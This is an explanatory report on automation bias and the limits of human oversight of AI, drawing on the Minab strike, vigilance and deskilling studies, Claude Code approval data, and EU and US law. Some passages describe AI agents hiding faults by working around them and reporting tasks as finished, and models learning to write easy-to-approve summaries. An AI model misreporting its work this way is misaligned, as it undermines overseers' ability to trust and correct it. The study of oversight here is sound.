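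The officials blamed a combination of old intelligence, the rush to finish the target list, too much reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths. US Central Command, which ran the strikes, had cut its team for that work from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

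The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Any who took the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound made an error of omission. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The new feature suggests that such a check was technically possible and that users needed it, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

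Another part of the reporting points away from automation bias, because it describes commanders overriding correct computer warnings. The Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some records were years out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway. Two sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

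Analysts updated some records before the war, starting with mobile and more threatening targets, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This makes military sense, since a missile launcher can move overnight. But a building can change from a barracks to a school without moving. An old record with correct coordinates may then be more dangerous to civilians than one with wrong coordinates, because a missile aimed with it will hit the building.

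It is also unclear what part, if any, Anthropic's model Claude played in the strike. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites sources who said tools such as Claude helped flag potential targets in the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought the military had respected the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how Claude was used.

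Commanders reportedly approved the strikes, which suggests that Amodei was right about who decided. But a commander who makes the final decision after glancing at a list satisfies the principle as fully as one who studies recent images first.

The Pentagon has announced little beyond the investigation. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said a general from outside Central Command would lead it and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Cohen reports that the investigator submitted findings in April. An official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

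A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the US had been reckless in failing to update its records and confirm that the building was a military target. Such missions don't bring criminal cases, but national courts and international tribunals can use their findings in criminal investigations, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the report.

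### Which cases are evidence of automation bias

In all four cases, somebody had access to contrary evidence. It is much harder to show that they neglected it because of the machine, since people also neglect evidence when they want to save time or protect themselves, or when they don't know it exists.

| Case | Deference to the machine | Self-protection | Old data | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
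| Horizon | Likely among investigators and jurors who didn't know about the bugs | Strong: senior staff knew of bugs and denied them | Not a cause | Minor |
| Invented citations | Strong when the lawyer never looks the case up | Common after someone challenges the citation | Not a cause | Likely in many cases |
| Face-recognition arrests | Strong where the match contradicted plain facts | Possible after the arrest | Some matches used old photos | Likely |
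| Minab | Reported by unnamed officials, for some staff | Possible in the delay since the strike | Strong | Strong |

The invented citations are probably the best evidence of harm from deference. The lawyers could easily have checked the machine's output, had a professional duty to do so and stood to lose a good deal if it was wrong. No employer benefited from the mistake. But lawyers also copy citations from old briefs without reading the decisions, so deference to the machine may not fully explain the mistake. To measure the machine's effect, researchers would need to know how often lawyers check citations from a junior colleague.

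Face-recognition arrests may also involve deference to software, but this is harder to establish when a witness has identified the suspect too. A detective who arrested Trevis Williams could say that he trusted the victim's choice of photo rather than the software. But she had described a man much shorter and lighter than Williams. The detective may have accepted her choice despite her description because the match had already persuaded him. That is an inference about one case, and the reported cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Police don't publish how often they check a match and drop it.

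Horizon, often used as the standard example of excessive trust in computers, clearly shows how the law can protect a faulty one. It is weaker evidence of a psychological bias, because the judges were applying a legal presumption that would have bound even a judge who distrusted computers, and the senior staff who knew about the bugs had a motive to hide them. Accounts kept without computers could have led to similar injustice if the organisation that kept them had also prosecuted people and denied its mistakes.

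Minab is the weakest evidence at present. Old data and haste could explain the strike without any deference to AI, and American forces have made similar mistakes without it. In August 2021, they misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same kind of error. If that happened at Minab, Maven may have mattered mainly because it let planners approve more targets than they had time to check.

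The Pentagon's records might show whether the people who reviewed the site saw the warning about its age, whether anyone opened a recent image, and whether the staff who expected Maven to flag problems would otherwise have checked for themselves.

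## Why human reviewers miss errors: attention, workload and loss of skill

Haste may have contributed to what went wrong at Minab, but reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. People are bad at watching for rare events, and reviewing a good AI system's output requires exactly that, because nearly all of it is right. Reviewers may also have more to read than they can take in, or lack the skill to recognise a mistake.

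### How attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blips that German submarines made. Although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

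In Mackworth's "clock test", a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps, and the person watching had to report each skip. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

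Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a 30-minute break restored performance completely. Some people also worked for two hours while expecting a telephone call, and they improved sharply when they were urged by phone after the first hour to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, treats the call as a useful interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself. If that is right, giving reviewers a break will help more than telling them to be vigilant.

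Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background. They may detect signals just as well but want more evidence before reporting them, because they have learned that signals are rare. Or they may stop looking for a while. These explanations are hard to separate using false alarms. Someone who has become more cautious will raise fewer of them, but someone who has stopped looking will raise none, and most of these experiments produce very few to begin with.

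The clock test is more like watching an agent's actions scroll past on a screen than checking benefits files. Its signals vanished after a moment, as the agent's actions may, whereas a clerk can look at a file for as long as the day's work allows. Detection also declined little or not at all in some experiments with many complicated displays, even over several hours, although people still missed a good many signals. The decline in the clock test is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a clerk with a varied pile of files will miss.

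### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even if it stays in view. For *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, with no time limit. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

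There are two main explanations for why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target. They also want stronger evidence before they say a target is present. A third possibility is that they get into the habit of pressing the "no" key. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. But Kunar points out that in later experiments people still missed rare targets more often, even after researchers had removed these slips.

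The effect also appears among experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The hospital's 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Only about 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

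Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The two readings differed in more than the share of cases with cancer, so the comparison is imperfect. But the radiologists missed more in the clinic, where they presumably had more reason to be careful because they thought a real patient was waiting.

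People may miss extremely rare targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

These findings suggest that people may catch a smaller share of an accurate AI system's errors at work than they did in the experiments with planted errors, where wrong advice was common. But spotting a tumour in an image is a different task from spotting a bad recommendation, and none of these studies varied how often an AI system was wrong, so the size of the effect on people who check AI is unknown.

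### The ironies of automation

Automation can also leave people less able to step in. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

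Taking over from a machine is harder for someone who has been watching it than for someone who has been doing the work. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may be a novice again after a long spell of monitoring. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal.

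The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds lacks that knowledge. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a system instead of operating it lose track of its state, so they are slow to notice a failure and poorly prepared to correct it.

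Machines can also hide problems. An automatic controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings steady until the leak is too big to control. AI agents similarly hide a fault when they work around it and report that the task is finished.

Requiring operators to show that they are paying attention may not help. Plants have long made them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who must type "income checked" before approving each file could easily type it without checking the income.

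Plants install computers to make certain decisions better and faster than people can, and then have people check those decisions. She called this checking "an impossible task". If a decision depends on more factors than the operator can follow, the operator can't verify it in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument is convincing for a fast process but too pessimistic for many office decisions, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A clerk who can't match the benefits system's speed can still compare the €2,150 on a payslip with the €2,400 on the card by the keyboard. The difficulty Bainbridge described returns when a system's recommendation rests on hundreds of weak clues, as a fraud score may, because the clerk has no single fact to look up.

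Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene and their operators therefore get almost no practice at work. That spending could reduce the staff savings a manager bought the system for.

### Does better AI make oversight worse?

People sometimes conclude from all this that more accurate AI makes human oversight worse. That is partly true, but worse oversight doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The number of errors that get past a reviewer is:

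missed errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves:

| Situation | Decisions | Error rate | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, alert reviewer | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Slightly better system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Much better system, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 6 |
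| Much better system, no reviewer | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 10 |
| Much better system, inattentive reviewer, more work | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 60 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 40%, but the number that get through in 1,000 cases still drops from 20 to six. Without a reviewer, ten would get through. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses a fifth of them, so a new system that makes fewer than a fifth as many errors as the old one lets fewer errors through with no reviewer than the old one did with a good reviewer.

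The danger is greater with a modest improvement. If the error rate only halves and the reviewer relaxes as much as in the third row, 30 errors get through where 20 did before. The reviewer must catch more than 60% of the remaining errors for the improvement to do any good. An office could be worse off with a slightly better system, particularly if its staff had heard that the new version was excellent.

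The measured effect of rarity is too small to cause this by itself. In the search for tools, 1,000 displays would have produced about 35 misses when half contained a tool, 16 when a tenth did and three when one in 100 did. The miss rate rose as tools became rarer, but the number of tools fell much faster. In the game with illegal items, however, a rarer item could cause slightly more misses. An item that appears in 0.15% of searches and is missed 73% of the time causes about 1.1 misses per 1,000 searches, compared with 0.8 for an item that appears in 1% and is missed 8% of the time. If reviewers miss AI errors in the same way, making errors rarer may eventually do little to reduce the number missed. But the items in the game may also have differed in how easy they were to see.

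In the last row of the table, sixty errors get through because the office now makes ten times as many decisions. Claimants are still better off if clerks would otherwise have decided the other 9,000 claims by hand and made more mistakes. But if nobody would have made those decisions, as when cheap AI leads an office to investigate ten times as many families for fraud, the extra errors harm people whom the office would have left alone.

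Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when they have more items to check. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 items take about 83 hours to review, just over two weeks of full-time work for one person. If the office still allows only the eight hours and 20 minutes that 1,000 items used to take, the reviewer has three seconds for each. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare two numbers but not to read a family's papers. At five minutes each, 10,000 items would take more than 800 hours.

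Better systems may also make fewer obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch, even if reviewers paid just as much attention.

### Approving an agent's every step

The person who checks an AI agent is usually the one who gave it the task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences. The two roles conflict because time spent checking delays the result the user wants, whereas reviewing is part of a benefits clerk's job.

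An agent also produces far more for reviewers to check than a single recommendation, including its result, its reasoning text, the tools it chose, the settings it gave them and its exchanges with other agents. A user who wants to know why the agent changed its plan may have to combine information from several of these, and some of that information may already be lost.

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, as Anthropic's Claude Code originally did by default. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

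A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. To find out whether users are checking, someone has to plant dangerous commands and count how many the users stop.

Anthropic measured how often testers stopped dangerous commands, according to the blog Hyrax. They stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall as the session went on.

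Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, unless the people who had long sessions were less careful from the start. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers let through five out of six dangerous commands. If ten of an agent's 10,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer at the early rate would stop one or two of them, and a tired reviewer would probably stop none or one. Rest would not help if testers didn't understand what some commands would do, or couldn't easily see the danger in one line without knowing the rest of the system, and both may have happened here.

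Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of agents' plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through single requests by reflex. That is plausible, since a plan is shorter than the work it leads to and states the agent's goal. But people also reject plans because they want something different, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Anthropic published its comparison while making the automatic checker the default for most of its subscribers. It also reported that business customers who used the checker completed about 25% more code changes. The company therefore had a commercial reason to show that human approval works badly. People guarding their own data might also do better than testers. But even reviewers who caught dangerous commands at several times the rate Anthropic measured would miss many of them.

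Experienced users often stop approving each step. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have had about 750 sessions. This could reflect growing complacency, but Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same company's finding that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, especially during complex tasks. They may have moved from checking everything badly to watching for signs of trouble, which could well be a better use of their attention. Nobody has shown how many of the agent's errors they catch this way, and Bainbridge thought people were poor at this kind of monitoring.

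Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well and reward similar behaviour in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model could learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken the next user's check further. They offer no measurement of this predicted effect, but the mechanism is the same as in training on user ratings that favour flattery.

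### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs. The best evidence on loss of skill (deskilling) comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps, or growths, on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors especially want to find adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer.

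A 2025 study in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, as Sánchez reports.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

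| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Looked back at records from before and after AI arrived | Planned in advance; the same doctors in all three phases |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI again | While still using it on other patients | After losing access to it |
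| Finds before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%; inexperienced 31.9% |
| Finds with AI | Not part of the comparison | Experienced 26.7%; inexperienced 39.5% |
| Finds without AI afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%; inexperienced 36.3% |

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. Given the number of patients in the Polish study, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. For experienced doctors in Norway, the published interval implies a change between a fall of about five points and a rise of about two. A real fall of three points would fit both studies, so the Norwegian trial didn't rule out deskilling, even though it found none.

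The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors had AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, so they may have got used to waiting for the software's marks. Pedersen and colleagues cite research showing that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, and this habit might carry over to patients examined without it. The Norwegian doctors had no software in the last phase, so they had time to lose any bad habit they had picked up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but temporary. A hospital whose AI fails for an afternoon resembles the Polish centres, while one that cancels its subscription is more like the Norwegian clinics.

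Experienced doctors in Norway may also not have depended much on the software. It didn't raise their detection rate while they had it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. It did help the inexperienced doctors, and their rate after they stopped using it wasn't significantly different from their rate before they had it, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. But these doctors were still learning. They recorded their first-phase colonoscopies an average of about seven months after joining the study, and their last-phase ones after about 24. They might have improved in that time without AI, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

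The choice of measure may matter too. In a separate trial that Sánchez describes, similar software mostly helped doctors find small adenomas. If doctors who come to depend on it start to miss mainly small ones, the loss would show up in the Polish study but only partly in the Norwegian trial, which did not count polyps under 5 mm. Small growths are also the least dangerous, so such a loss would do less harm than readers might infer from the headline figure.

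A more basic weakness of the Polish study is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. It also covered only six months in one country, and changes in the patients or the season might have affected the results. The researchers still found an association with AI after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The Norwegian trial had a stronger design because it was planned from the start and compared each doctor's performance with and without AI, but it also lacked a group that worked without AI throughout. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then tested everyone without it, would answer the question much better than either study.

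Even if the loss of skill were lasting, the software could still do more good than harm. In the separate trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose a clinic gained those 14.4 points on patients examined with AI and lost six points on the rest. It would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI for at least 30% of them. Patients examined without AI would be worse off, and they might not know that their doctor had become less observant.

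### Skills that people never learn

Newcomers who use AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors or clerks could lose. Bainbridge noticed this problem in the first automated plants, which relied on operators who had once run the process by hand. The next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Programming may be an early test of whether relying on AI erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. These developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found it hard to locate and repair even simple faults. They also relied too heavily on the agent when working in a programming language they didn't know well, where they had the most to learn. These findings describe how developers work with an agent, but don't show that they would have lost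 any ability if it were taken away, since anyone needs time to understand a program they didn't write.

Evidence about thinking in general is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between parts of the brain, but that might mean only that the task was easier. Similarly, people presumably think less about arithmetic while using a calculator, but finding out whether they have forgotten how to multiply requires testing them without it.

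Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and most never need to. If the AI is always available and more accurate than the person, the unaided skill may have little value for doing the work. But people who check the AI's work still need the skill to recognise a wrong answer.

Suppose the benefits office hires a clerk a year after it starts using the system. The older clerks have worked out hundreds of incomes from payslips, and if the system refused a family on €2,150 a month, some would notice that such a family used to qualify. The new clerk has only seen the system's figures and remembers no earlier limit to compare the refusal with.

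## What the law asks of human overseers and who is blamed

European law will eventually require the benefits office to train a clerk like this one and give them authority to overrule its system. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for checking a file or say what share of the system's errors the clerk must catch.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help authorities decide who receives public benefits, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even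 when people misuse the system in ways the provider could reasonably foresee.

The article lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

| What an overseer must be able to do | What this could mean at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | The clerk knows where the income limit comes from and notices a jump in refusals |
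| Remain aware of automation bias | The clerk knows that people tend to approve whatever the screen recommends |
| Interpret the output correctly | The clerk knows that "refuse" means the income is above the limit in the software, which may not be the legal limit |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | The clerk can pay a family that the system would refuse |
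| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | A supervisor can halt all pending refusals |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a clerk who handles single files might not need a button that stops the whole system.

The second item is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its drafting history doesn't explain why. They also question whether requiring awareness is enough, or whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. Their doubt seems justified, since the students in the 1999 flight simulation knew that their aid could make mistakes and most still followed its wrong directives. A provider could try to satisfy this item with a paragraph in the manual, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a clerk was unaware of the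 bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for complying with the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is potentially much stronger. If reviewers in a realistic trial missed nearly all of a system's errors, its provider would have trouble arguing that people can oversee it effectively. But Article 14 doesn't require such a trial or set a limit on how many errors reviewers can miss.

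### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

A second check helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each catches 60% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if 30% of the wrong matches are lookalikes that nobody could tell apart from a photo, each reviewer could still catch 60% overall by doing well on the rest, yet about 31% of the wrong matches would get past both. Catching the lookalikes would require at least one reviewer to use other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, but the rule doesn't specify what verification involves.

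EU or national law can also set the rule aside for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule may therefore not cover wrongful arrests like that of Angela Lipps, who spent months in jail after a false face match. A separate rule does forbid police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded images.

### Who has to do what

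The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
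- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- suspend the system and alert the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

A benefits office that developed its own system would have both sets of duties.

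Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many files a clerk must finish. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An office that gives each clerk 60 files a day might argue that it has met its duty because the clerks are trained and have permission to overrule the system. A regulator could reasonably answer that "necessary support" includes enough time, although the article doesn't mention time.

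### When these duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amendment in July postponing them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

| Type of high-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
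|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use by the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 at the latest; earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other systems already on the market or in use by then | Only if the design changes significantly |

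If the benefits office introduced its system today and didn't change its design, it could wait until August 2030 to comply. A private employer with an old hiring tool might never have to comply, though few companies are likely to leave their AI software unchanged for long.

The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but needn't guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for trained overseers will eventually cover high-risk systems, but until then only the weaker of the two duties applies.

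### When is a decision made solely by a machine?

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

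The scope of the rule depends on how "solely" is interpreted. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the rule just by paying somebody to press "approve". They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in certain decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

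The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Involving a person at the bank in the loan decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

A clerk who sees only the model's summary has the authority to change a refusal but lacks the relevant data. The family could reasonably argue that the refusal was solely automated, although the office might reply that national law authorises automated decisions of this kind. A high approval rate alone would not settle the argument.

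The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), it suggests that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself and design the oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

Article 22 may soon change, as the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. A lender could rely on the exception even if an employee could have made the decision. The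 Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the wider package in October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing article applies until the two agree on a text.

### Twelve assumptions about overseers

These laws work only if the people they rely on can do the job. In September 2025 the EDPS examined 12 common assumptions about human oversight and explained how each can fail:

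| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may have no means of recognising them |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | A recommendation affects which options people consider |
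| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept the output because a machine produced it |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they overrule a system that turns out to be right |
| People and machines work better together | The combination can have the weaknesses of both |
| Overseers have the tools to override the system | The controls may be slow or confusing |
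| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Subtle errors go unnoticed, and the organisation may test less because it expects people to catch them |
| Overseers know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Overseers are able to do it | They may be distracted, or unable to take over in time |
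| Overseers have suitable intentions | Their employer may reward speed over fairness |

Poland's public employment service lacked several conditions for effective human oversight at once. From 2014 to 2019, its software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so teaching advisers about automation bias would have done little good.

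Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many passed notices on without a proper check.

The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even an alert, skilled reviewer who is free to overrule the machine can approve an unfair decision because it suits the employer.

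Most of the EDPS's evidence consists of examples chosen to show that an assumption can fail, so it doesn't show how often these assumptions fail. Some of the examples are also ambiguous. For instance, the EDPS blames two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on over-reliance on automation, but it also describes the pilots as distrusting the automatic system and struggling to override it.

### A human-review law in Washington State

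Some American states have their own human-review rules. A law Washington State passed in 2020 requires state and local agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" when they use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, jobs or criminal justice. The law defines this as review by people who have had specified training and have the authority to alter the decision.

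That definition covers two of the things a reviewer needs but omits time and access to other evidence. A trained officer who glanced at two similar faces and agreed with the software might satisfy it. The law's protection in criminal investigations is more concrete. Police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest.

The law also requires an agency to take three steps before using the software for such decisions. It must test the software in the conditions where it will operate, publish a report on how it plans to use it, and hold public meetings. The required test covers only the software, so an agency could pass it without finding out whether its reviewers notice wrong matches.

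### Green's argument against human-review rules

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some leave the final decision to a person, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they share a basic flaw:

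1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong.
3. The condition therefore gives much less protection than it seems to.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they might otherwise have had to repair or reject.
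5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can point to the person who was supposed to catch it.

On this view, a weak check can be worse than none. Suppose an office adopts a system that wrongly refuses 50 families in every 1,000, but only because a clerk will review each refusal. If the clerk catches ten of the errors, the system still harms the other 40 families, and without the review the office would have rejected it.

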